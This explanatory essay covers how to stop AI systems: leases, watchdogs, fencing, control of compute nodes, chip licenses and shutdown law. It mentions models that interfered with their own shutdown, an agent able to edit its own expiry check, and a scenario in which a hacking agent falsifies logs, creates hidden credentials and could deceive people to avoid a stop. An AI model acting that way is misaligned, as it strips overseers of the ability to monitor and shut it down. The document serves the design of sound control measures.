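At 60 miles an hour the timer runs for 40 seconds, and at 30 miles an hour for 80. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in both cases, so the formula in effect limits how far it can travel without any sign of an alert engineer. Below 20 miles an hour, the rule sets a fixed time of about two minutes. An AI agent could have a similar limit, because it can do much more in a minute on a busy day than on a quiet one. The bookkeeping company could require a renewal after every 50 payments or $10,000 in payments, whichever comes first.

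A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that counts down from, say, ten seconds, and a computer's software has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the software freezes, the counter runs out and a circuit restarts the processor. The watchdog usually triggers only a restart, so by itself it does not shut the computer down.

Programmers can repeat the Waterfall mistake here by having a small background routine reset the counter, because that routine may keep resetting it after the main program has frozen. A better design resets the counter only after checking that each important task has made progress. Even then, a watchdog detects only a stuck program, so it won't catch an agent that is paying fraudulent invoices and still resetting the counter on time.

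### Leases

A lease is permission that expires unless somebody renews it. The idea comes from Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, who wanted to let workstations keep copies of files from a central server without ever using an outdated copy. It works in four steps:

1. A workstation fetches a file, and the server grants it a lease of, say, ten seconds.
2. During those ten seconds, the workstation can use its copy without asking the server again.
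3. If another user wants to change the file, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval.
4. If a leaseholder can't be reached, the server waits for its lease to expire and then makes the change.

Leases get around the limit that the two generals problem sets on confirming a shutdown. If a distant node may run only while it has a valid lease, an engineer can stop renewing the lease, wait for it to expire, and conclude that the node is off. Gray and Cheriton describe this as the ability to draw conclusions from the passage of time, possibly without any communication.

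The conclusion depends on accurate clocks. If the leaseholder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the holder may go on using a lease after it has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors make the holder give up its lease too early, which is harmless apart from some extra traffic. As a precaution, the holder shortens its lease by the time the message took to arrive and by an allowance for clock error.

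A server that crashes may also lose its record of the leases it has granted. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy is for the server to save the length of the longest lease it has granted, and to wait that long after restarting before it allows any changes.

In a model of a file system at Stanford, short leases added little load to the server. Ten-second leases cut the traffic for checking copies to about a tenth of what checking at every use required, and total server load was within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never expired.

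### A 60-second lease, worked through

Suppose the bookkeeping company sets up a renewal service at site C. Each of the 100 nodes requests a renewal every 10 seconds, and each renewal lets the node run for 60 seconds from the time of the request.

A node at site B renews its permission to run at 2:00:00, and the link to C fails one second later. The node may run until 2:01:00, 59 seconds after the failure. If the link instead fails at 2:00:09, just before the next renewal, the node may run for only 51 more seconds. A node's permission therefore expires between 50 and 60 seconds after the link fails.

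It may take longer to stop in practice. If its clock runs 1% slow, which would be a serious fault, 60 seconds on that clock last 60.6 seconds. If the node then gives its programs the usual 30 seconds to finish, the total is

60 + 0.6 + 30 = 90.6 seconds.

An engineer who wants to restart the work at site A should therefore wait more than a minute and a half. Killing the programs immediately would cut most of the last 30 seconds from that wait, but could leave payments half finished.

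The spare renewals protect against lost messages. After the renewal at 2:00:00, a node stops by mistake only if the attempts at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 seconds all fail. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of six failures in a row is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. The 100 nodes make 864,000 attempts a day in total, so a false stop would happen roughly once in 3,000 years. If the sixth attempt comes a moment too late to count, five failures are enough to stop a node, and a false stop would happen about once in 30 years.

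Those numbers hold only if message losses are independent. If the renewal service goes down for two minutes, every attempt fails, and all 100 nodes stop within about a minute. One such outage a year would cause far more false stops than random message loss.

A longer lease survives longer outages, but it also lets a system run longer after its operator has stopped renewing it:

| Lease | Renewal attempts | Longest run after renewals end | Longest outage that stops nothing |
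| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | Every 10 seconds | About 60 seconds | About 50 seconds |
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | About an hour | About 50 minutes |
| 30 days | Every day | About 30 days | About 29 days |

The credentials from site C last an hour, so they already work as a lease on access to the banks, though not on computation. If the agent programs replaced them every ten minutes instead of waiting until they had nearly expired, a half-hour outage at C would not interrupt anything. An outage as long as the AWS one in October 2025 would still be a problem.

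A 30-day lease would have outlasted that outage. But it would not stop a fraud in progress, because the agent could keep paying invoices for a month. A lease that long makes more sense as a backstop for stolen or abandoned machines. Proposals for expiring licenses on AI chips work on a similar principle. A long lease also needs a clock that keeps time while the machine is off and that nobody can set back.

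The company can use a lease and a stop command together. The command stops the nodes faster when the control path works, and the lease limits how long they run when it doesn't.

### Fencing

Suppose a node at site B loses contact, its lease runs out, and a node at site A takes over its invoices. This is safe only if the node at B has stopped, and a lease alone can't ensure that. The program at B might check its lease with one second left and find it valid. The operating system then pauses the program for 20 seconds, as it may do when memory runs short. When the program resumes, it sends the payment without checking the lease again, although site A has already paid the same supplier.

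Fencing prevents this by cutting the old node off before its replacement starts work. The most direct method is to have the node's management controller switch off the power and confirm that it is off. This requires a working connection to the controller, and the fault that silenced the node may have broken that too. The replacement cannot take over until the confirmation arrives.

Another method lets the node run but makes its orders useless. The company could route all payments through a gateway of its own:

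1. The renewal service gives the node at B a lease with the number 41.
2. After that lease expires, it gives the node at A number 42.
3. Before A starts work, the gateway records 42 as the current number.
4. The node at B resumes and sends a payment order marked 41, which the gateway rejects.

This works even if B's clock is wrong, because the gateway compares numbers instead of times. But it protects only what passes through the gateway. If the node at B can also reach a bank directly, the old order still gets through.

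Fencing can go wrong in a network partition. If A and B lose contact with each other but can both still reach the management controllers, each may treat the other as failed and switch it off. Engineers usually prevent this by adding a third voter, here at site C. A site can fence the other only with C's vote, which C gives to one site at a time.

### Who enforces the expiry

Something has to stop the node when its lease runs out. The easiest choice is the agent program, which could check the time before every tool call and exit if the lease has expired. But a bug or a freeze could disable the check along with the rest of the program, and an agent with a shell tool might be able to edit it. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee has the same weakness. It doesn't cover certain Byzantine failures, in which a machine misbehaves arbitrarily instead of crashing, such as a leaseholder that ignores the rules.

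A timer in a separate program on the same node is somewhat better, but anyone who gains full control of the node can change both programs. A timer in the hypervisor or the management controller is harder to reach. For payments, the strongest place for a timer is the bank or the gateway, which can refuse an expired credential whatever happens on the node. Refusing the credential doesn't end the computation, so the company also needs a timer outside the node to stop it.

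Perez similarly argues, based on tests in which models interfered with their own shutdown, that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. HSE likewise says that a plant's protective systems should be sufficiently independent of its ordinary controls. It also recommends that a trip signal act directly on the final switch where possible, because programmable parts in between can fail unpredictably.

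A separate safety system can still be attacked. Perez describes Triton, malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that shut a plant down safely. Investigators found it in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. This is one reason to use controllers that stop the process when something is wrong with them.

If a script at site C renews every lease automatically, the nodes stop when the link breaks but not when the company's staff have stopped paying attention. This is why the alerter requires some action from the engineer. An employee could approve the next day's renewals each evening, but a person who clicks the same button every night may soon do it without looking.

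### Three systems that lose contact

So far, the only response when no command arrives has been to stop. A system can also hand its work to a person or another machine, or continue with reduced powers, doing only what is safe without supervision. The best option depends on how each would affect the people who rely on the system.

A driverless car that loses its link to the company's support staff at 65 miles an hour should not shut down its computer, because nobody would be steering. It should use its own sensors to leave the traffic and park before shutting down. If it has only entered a tunnel, it should drive through first, because stopping inside when a 60-second lease expired would create a hazard. The lease's expiry should end the car's permission to continue the trip without cutting power to the steering software. Current British trains work similarly, Perez explains. When a passenger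 pulls the alarm between two stations, the train does not brake automatically, and the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

The second system monitors 40 hospital patients, warns nurses about dangerous changes and adjusts some drug doses. If it simply stops, the warnings stop too, and a nurse may take the silence to mean that everyone is well. It would be safer for the system to keep monitoring and warning, leave doses at the last level a doctor approved, and sound an alarm so that staff take over the adjustments.

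That alarm does not complete the handover. For well-designed industrial systems, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. The hospital system should therefore keep its reduced role until a specific person has accepted the work. One argument against letting it continue at all is that the supplier may have ended the renewals on purpose because the warnings had become unreliable. The staff need the supplier's phone number and a way to switch the system off themselves.

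A research agent that tests computer programs on rented servers is the easiest of the three cases. If it stops, the laboratory loses the work since the last saved copy and perhaps a night's computing. Nobody depends on its next answer, and the operator may know little about what it will try next, so stopping after a minute without a command is a sensible default. But if the agent also controls a laboratory heater, the heater needs its own safe state, such as a thermostat that switches it off without instruction from the agent.

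The bookkeeping company can combine all three responses by giving different powers leases of different lengths, so that a brief fault delays a few payments and only a long one stops the service. After one minute without a renewal, the gateway refuses new payments, but the agent can still read and match invoices. After ten minutes, employees take over urgent payrolls through the banks' websites. After an hour, a timer outside the nodes ends the computation.

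### The risk of a mass shutdown

A stop-on-silence rule lets attackers stop a system just by blocking its renewal messages, whereas forging a stop command would require a valid credential. If thousands of cars or hospitals relied on the same renewal service, an attack on it or a software bug could stop them all at once. People do misuse stopping devices that are easy to set off. According to Perez, one British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

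If a system instead keeps running when no command arrives, cutting the control path prevents a remote shutdown. A thief who has taken over the servers could do this, as could the agent itself if it can change network settings. An unwanted stop is only a nuisance for the research agent, while an unwanted continuation could be serious. For the hospital's warning system, an unwanted stop is usually the more serious failure.

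To make a mass shutdown less likely, the company could run three renewal servers at different sites and let a node continue if any two of them agree. If each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are down at once about 0.03% of the time. Requiring only one server would lower the chance of losing renewal to one in a million, but an intruder who controlled that server could then keep every node running. Requiring two prevents any single faulty or compromised server from stopping the nodes or keeping them running. The calculation doesn't hold if all three run the same faulty software, and HSE warns that identical backup controllers are extremely vulnerable to a shared fault. Separate groups of customers should also have separate renewal services, so that one failure can't affect every customer.

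Restarting also carries risks. If 100 nodes start up as soon as renewals return, they may overload the login service, as the waiting servers did in the AWS outage. They would also resume without a new decision, so the stop would only be a pause. HSE advises against letting trips reset themselves without good reason. For the bookkeeping service, an automatic restart might be reasonable after a known network fault, but not after an unexplained loss of renewals.

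Frequent false stops, like false alarms, tempt people to weaken the mechanism, for example by extending every lease to a year. HSE expects plants to control such overrides by setting rules about who may authorize them and recording each one. The company should also test that the leases still work. American railroads test an alerter before departure by letting its timer run out and checking that the brakes apply. The company could withhold renewals from one node each month, time how long it takes to stop, and check that the scheduler has not started the same program elsewhere.

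## Who controls a compute node

The bookkeeping company can stop renewing a node's lease, but it doesn't own the server or the building that houses it. If the timer fails or someone has removed it, stopping the node requires another form of control. Five kinds of control matter, and a different party may hold each one.

### Five kinds of control

There are five kinds of control over a compute node. Legal title is ownership of the machine, and physical custody is possession of the room it stands in. Administrator access is holding credentials that can change or end what the machine runs. Whoever holds the signing keys controls the firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware, because the machine accepts only versions with a valid signature. The fifth kind is control of the account that pays for the machine.

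For one rented node at site B, the division looks like this:

| Kind of control | Who holds it | Can the holder stop the node? | Can the holder keep the agent from resuming? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal title | Cloud provider | Not by title alone | No |
| Physical custody | Landlord | Yes, by cutting the power, probably to a whole rack | No, because the scheduler can restart the work at site A |
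| Administrator access | Operator inside the rented server, cloud provider beneath it | Yes, while the control path works | The operator can, by removing the scheduler's declarations |
| Firmware signing keys | Makers of the server and its processors | Not usually while it is running | Only if the node has to load new firmware |
| Paying account | Operator | Yes, by deleting the server | Only if nobody else can use the account |

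Suppose the cloud provider raises money by selling its servers at B to an investor and leasing them back. The investor owns 50 machines but has no password for them and no key to the building. To shut one down, the investor has to persuade the provider or the landlord to do it, or ask a court to order it.

Anyone with physical custody of a node or administrator access to it can stop it directly. The landlord has custody and can cut the power no matter who has the passwords. The cloud provider has administrator access and can switch the node off through its management controller, so it needs the landlord's help only if that control path fails. The landlord and the provider should agree in advance how the landlord will verify that a request from the provider is genuine.

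An employee who can log in to the account that pays for the servers can delete them all within minutes. If the employee has lost the login and cancels the company's credit card instead, they have to wait for the provider to shut the servers down for nonpayment, which may take weeks.

The maker of a processor can refuse to sign new firmware, or sign a version that will not start. Neither step affects a node that keeps running its current firmware. The maker can use its signing key to stop a running machine only if the machine must keep obtaining something signed, which is the idea behind chip licenses.

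Keeping the agent stopped usually takes both administrator access inside the servers and control of the account used to rent them. With administrator access alone, the company can end the programs, but someone who controls the account can rent new servers and restart the programs there. With both, the company can remove the scheduler's declarations, delete the servers and prevent new ones from starting.

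A host with both physical custody and full administrator access can keep a program running even if everyone else wants it stopped. The host can leave the power on, ignore requests to end the program and unplug the management network, so that the owner, the account holder and the chip maker cannot reach the machine. Others can still refuse to serve the program. Banks can reject its payments, and site C can stop issuing credentials. That would stop the bookkeeping agent from working, but a program that needs only electricity and weights it already has would keep running.

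### Ways of losing control

An operator can lose control of a node without noticing, because the node keeps working. If the only engineer with a management credential leaves and nobody else has a record of the credential, the company finds out when it next needs to stop a node. The cloud provider can usually issue a new credential after checking the company's identity. Losing a firmware signing key is worse, because the manufacturer can no longer issue updates that its existing machines accept, even to fix a dangerous flaw.

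A thief who takes over the account a company uses to rent servers can delete them, rent new ones at the company's expense and change the password. The company still has its contract, and the provider still controls the hypervisor. But the company has to convince someone at the provider that it is the real customer when the thief appears to be the account holder.

Resale or theft passes custody to someone the original seller may never have heard of. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the usual route for smuggled AI chips. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang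 conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

A host may also refuse to cooperate. The landlord at B might decline to cut a rack's power because other tenants depend on it, or lock out the provider's staff during a rent dispute. If the landlord disconnects the provider's network but leaves the electricity on, the nodes keep running but nobody outside can reach them.

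The company may keep every kind of control over its own 100 nodes but have none over an outside machine running a copy of the weights. Researchers have suggested designing models to work only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be hard to use elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues rate this idea's technological readiness as low, which on their scale means it has no functional prototype.

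### Ways of keeping it

The simplest precaution is an inventory. For each node, the bookkeeping company should record the location, the serial number and who holds each kind of control, with a tested telephone number for each holder. It also needs a list of every copy of its model weights. OpenAI's search in July 2026 missed one version of its model.

The company also needs an out-of-band control path and someone who can travel to the machine if that path fails, as Facebook's engineers had to do in 2021. For the nodes at B, that person needs permission from both the landlord and the provider, and should arrange it before an emergency.

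Requiring several people to approve an action protects against a single stolen credential or a dishonest employee, but it slows the action down. The company could require two approvals to restart the service, change the account's owner or delete a key, but let any engineer on duty end a client's session, because ending one by mistake does little harm.

### Secure boot and attestation

Two hardware features help an operator keep control of what a distant machine loads. Secure boot works as a chain:

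1. When the machine powers on, a small program built permanently into the processor runs first.
2. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and loads it only if the signature is valid.
3. That firmware checks the piece after it, and so on, in a full chain, up to the operating system.

Attestation lets a remote verifier check which software a machine has loaded. The hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the fingerprints, using a key that stays inside the chip. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signed report.

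Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, loads only signed firmware and produces attestation reports, which a protected area of the server's main processor verifies. Nvidia fuses keys into each chip during manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware, describes these features. It also notes that protected computing on such chips did not yet cover jobs spread across several processors, so it could not be used to verify the largest training runs.

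Neither feature turns a machine off. A thief who steals an H100 cannot easily replace its firmware but can still run the chip with the maker's ordinary version. An attestation report covers only what the machine loaded, so an approved agent program passes even if it pays fraudulent invoices. A missing report is ambiguous, since the node may be off, disconnected or under someone else's control. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's protections do not defend the chip's operation from physical attack, because Nvidia designed them to separate cloud customers from each other.

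### Checking where a chip is

A chip that can prove its identity can also show roughly where it is. A landmark server, a computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most

300 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometers away.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the real distance limit is shorter than 900 kilometers.

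A quick reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy, and silence proves even less. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool collects each processor's temperature, power use, configuration and network delay, and signs the data with a certificate built into the chip, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States to run the tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors so far and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after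 delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

### Leased space, rented chips and released weights

In leased space, the landlord has custody of the servers, but the provider owns them. The landlord at B can stop the provider's servers but may not know which ones run the bookkeeping agent. The provider knows which ones but cannot enter without permission. The provider can stop the agent remotely on its own, but if the control path is down, stopping it requires both parties.

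A company that rents chips can control them from another country. Some Chinese AI companies rent computing power from overseas data centers with Nvidia chips instead of buying the chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The chips stay in the approved building, so they pass a location check, but the customer has administrator access inside the rented servers, which is enough to train a model. The cloud provider can withdraw that access, and Ansari describes such suspensions as already in wide use. The customer may then move to a provider in another country, and a provider has no control over machines that a company runs in its own building.

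The developer of openly released weights holds none of the five kinds of control over the machines that run them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them on their own machine, where only the host or administrator can stop the model. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch such weights after release, and that users can remove or forge the data showing where a model came from. The developer might sue someone for breaking the license, but it would first have to find the machine.

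A lock inside the chip could stop the AI on a machine like that, because it works regardless of who made the model or where the machine is. It would also stop everything else running on the chip.

### How a chip license works

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a chip that works only while it has recent permission. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The permission is a signed license, and thousands of small circuits called security blocks check for it separately:

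1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and withholds the part of the chip's work that it controls.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip sends the nonces to an authorizer, probably through its owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses a private key to sign a license for each nonce and returns the licenses.
4. Each block checks its license with a public key built into its circuit, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
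5. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops work until it receives another license.

The private key never goes into the chip, so taking the chip apart does not reveal it. An owner also cannot reuse an old license, because the block now uses a new nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a 128-bit nonce would match any of 36 trillion earlier licenses at about one in 10²⁵.

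The allowance runs down with use instead of with time. A license that covers one day of continuous work would last two days on a chip that works half the time. An authorizer that stops issuing licenses therefore knows how much more computing the chip can do, but not when it will stop. With a 60-second lease, by contrast, an engineer could wait for it to expire and conclude that the node was off.

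The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. This helps against theft, because a stolen chip that has been unplugged needs new licenses before it will work. But it hurts an honest owner whose power fails during a network outage. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which would allow time to restore contact but would not help a chip that has just restarted. Petrie also suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

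### Thousands of blocks in one chip

Each security block controls something simple that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or passing data in the right direction. If many blocks disable the functions they control, the chip's results are wrong. To use a stolen chip with Petrie's design, an attacker has to get past the great majority of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas in most computer security an attacker needs to succeed only once.

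If an intruder has a 99% chance of getting past each block without ruining the chip, the chance of getting past 1,000 blocks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The intruder would then have to repeat this for every chip. Petrie aims to prevent an organization with about $1 billion to spend from using more than 10,000 chips without authorization. Defending against a government with physical access to the chips is a more ambitious goal.

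Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room for standard protections against tampering, judging by how much circuitry such protections need in smart cards and payment terminals.

If identical blocks all shared one flaw, the 0.004% figure would be far too low, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs in one chip. Some blocks would use different signature methods, and others would use no cryptography and instead compare the license with a long secret that the chip shares with the authorizer.

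In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposes putting a license check in the firmware of chips that already verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure memory. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three features, and Petrie estimated that existing chips might support the scheme within a year. In one version that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance.

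Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure to check all the instructions and data going into and out of the AI chip. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks. But the enclosure is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the checks would slow the chip down.

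### Which parts exist

Ansari rated each mechanism in April 2026. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- |
| A cloud provider cuts off a customer | Currently deployable |
| Inspectors visit a data center | Currently deployable |
| Software checks a chip's location by timing replies | Near-term |
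| Attestation based on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling of chips already sold | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
| Several parties' keys needed to start a training run | Speculative |

The spread of Fleet Intelligence since then has brought software location checks closer to ordinary use, but embedded off-switches are much further away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the work began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips without these controls would still be running in the meantime.

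No lock is likely to withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to. For companies and criminal groups, bypassing the lock only has to cost more than complying. For governments, tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find, the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material.

### The dispute over chip locks

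In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia argued against building such controls into hardware. It calls a kill switch a single point of failure and a gift to hackers, and points out that its processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave officials access through keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

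Petrie's thousands of blocks make it hard to run a chip without permission, but an attacker who wants to stop chips from running can bypass the blocks and target the authorizer. Petrie acknowledges that destroying every copy of the private key would permanently disable the chips. Someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licenses. Keeping more copies reduces the risk of losing the key but increases the risk of theft.

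Dividing the key reduces the risk of both loss and theft. Suppose five organizations each hold a share, and any three can issue a license. If each share independently has a 2% chance of being lost, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.008%, compared with 2% for a single key. The same figures apply to theft, unless one government can put pressure on three of the five organizations. Petrie also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that one failure cannot affect them all.

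The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker because its escrowed keys gave access to private messages, whereas a license key only determines whether a chip runs. That holds only if the blocks contain nothing else, so Petrie proposes independent audits of the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Even then, the chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which may worry the owner of an air-gapped data center.

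Another objection is that whoever holds the key could misuse it. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. Ansari cites warnings that oppressive governments could misuse control over computing, and that established AI companies could use it against competitors and academic researchers. One proposed safeguard is to require approval from all or most of a group of governments, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

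Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that a license check might allow companies to sell chips that export rules would otherwise prohibit. A buyer who consents to the check in exchange for the chip knows about it from the start, but still depends on the authorizer afterwards.

Foreign buyers may distrust Nvidia's chips whether or not they contain a lock. In summer 2025, China's regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips, and Nvidia repeated that they contained no kill switches or backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). A lock under American control would give such suspicions a basis. Ansari reports that countries might treat it as a violation of their sovereignty, and cites a model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip industry. If buyers could get unlocked chips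 from another maker, the lock would not serve its purpose.

Some researchers want a lock for more than preventing smuggling. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above an agreed size, with chip licenses as one part of it. They accept that the necessary political will may not exist yet. A worldwide scheme would also need every maker of advanced chips to take part.

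For chips in known data centers, a lock adds fairly little, because the host or the cloud provider can already stop them. Barnett and colleagues rate restrictions at the data center as highly ready and restrictions built into the chip as not ready. The lock is most useful for stolen or smuggled chips and for hosts that refuse to stop theirs. But every chip with a lock is exposed to the risk of a mass failure, which is a good reason to leave locks out of processors for hospital scanners and radar, even if governments require them for exported data center chips.

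### The Chip Security Act

US legislation has so far focused on finding chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use a security mechanism against smuggling. On-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers could all qualify, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the version a House committee approved in March 2026.

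That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

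*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a proposed addition to the annual defense bill, includes a clause on kill switches. Under that clause, nothing in the amendment directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but the clause does not prohibit anyone from building one. The text excludes chips inside the United States and those not meant for AI data centers. It would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

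By December 4, 2026, no obstacles remained to including the act in the final defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

If the act becomes law, officials may learn that a chip has gone to the wrong country, but they will have no new way to turn it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That bill would require a license to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting.

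## Stopping a system whose operator does not act

The operator of an AI system can usually stop it, but may not want to, may not know that it should, or may have lost control of the machines. Suppose clients of the bookkeeping company report fraudulent payments and the company does nothing. Its managers may believe the payments are genuine, or the company may have collapsed while its account with the cloud provider is still in credit.

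The clients can tell their banks to refuse the agent's credentials, much as Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents from its servers in July 2026. That protects those clients, but the agent keeps running and can still pay fraudulent invoices for everyone else. To stop it, someone outside the company has to persuade or force another party to act.

### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system in six steps, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

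| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, operator | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
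| 4 | Shut down the data center | Whoever runs the building | They are unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect it from the network | Carriers, internet exchanges, landlord | There are many private companies to reach, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

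In the main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in leased data center space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. It sends the firm falsified logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. It also creates new credentials under the firm's own account, so nobody has a full list of the credentials to revoke. As in the bookkeeping example, the developer has no control over this copy.

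The scenario is deliberately moderate, so officials would have to follow the law, whereas they might ignore legal obstacles in a threat to civilization. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that a court order is the realistic way to force a shutdown.

They give four reasons why the earlier rungs might all fail: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to act, its own systems are compromised, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a stop. The failures would then not be independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly understate the risk. For example, if each of the first five rungs failed one time in ten, multiplying would give only a one in 100,000 chance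 of all five failing together.

Courts can move quickly once investigators know what to ask for. In 2010 and 2011, emergency court cases in the United States targeted two botnets (networks of hijacked computers). But Perez observes that detecting a threat and finding the machines behind it takes just as long, however quickly a judge acts.

An agency that already has the power to order a stop can act without going to court first. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, European regulators on March 12 and the US Federal Aviation Administration on March 13. The American order took effect immediately, before anyone had established the cause. According to Perez, no American law written for AI gives an agency comparable power over a running system. In June 2026 the US government had to use export controls against Anthropic's models.

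### Why cutting the power may not stop a data center

A data center's backup supply keeps the servers running when grid power is lost, even if someone cut it off on purpose. Suppose the utility disconnects site B at 2:00 on Monday afternoon. Batteries take over at once, and diesel generators start within about a minute. If the tanks hold fuel for 48 hours, the nodes can run until Wednesday afternoon, or longer if a truck brings more. An agent making ten fraudulent payments an hour could make 480 more in those 48 hours.

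Backup power took over in this way in July 2024 in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. A fault on a transmission line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and protective equipment switched dozens of data centers to their own power supply. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

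The event in Virginia shows that the switch to backup power needs no decision by anyone on site. It was not a test of a forced shutdown, because nobody was trying to stop the servers. A utility can't confirm a shutdown from its own meters, because a site running on generators draws nothing from the grid. A sudden loss of demand on that scale can also disturb the voltage for other customers, so the utility would need to plan a deliberate cut with the grid operator.

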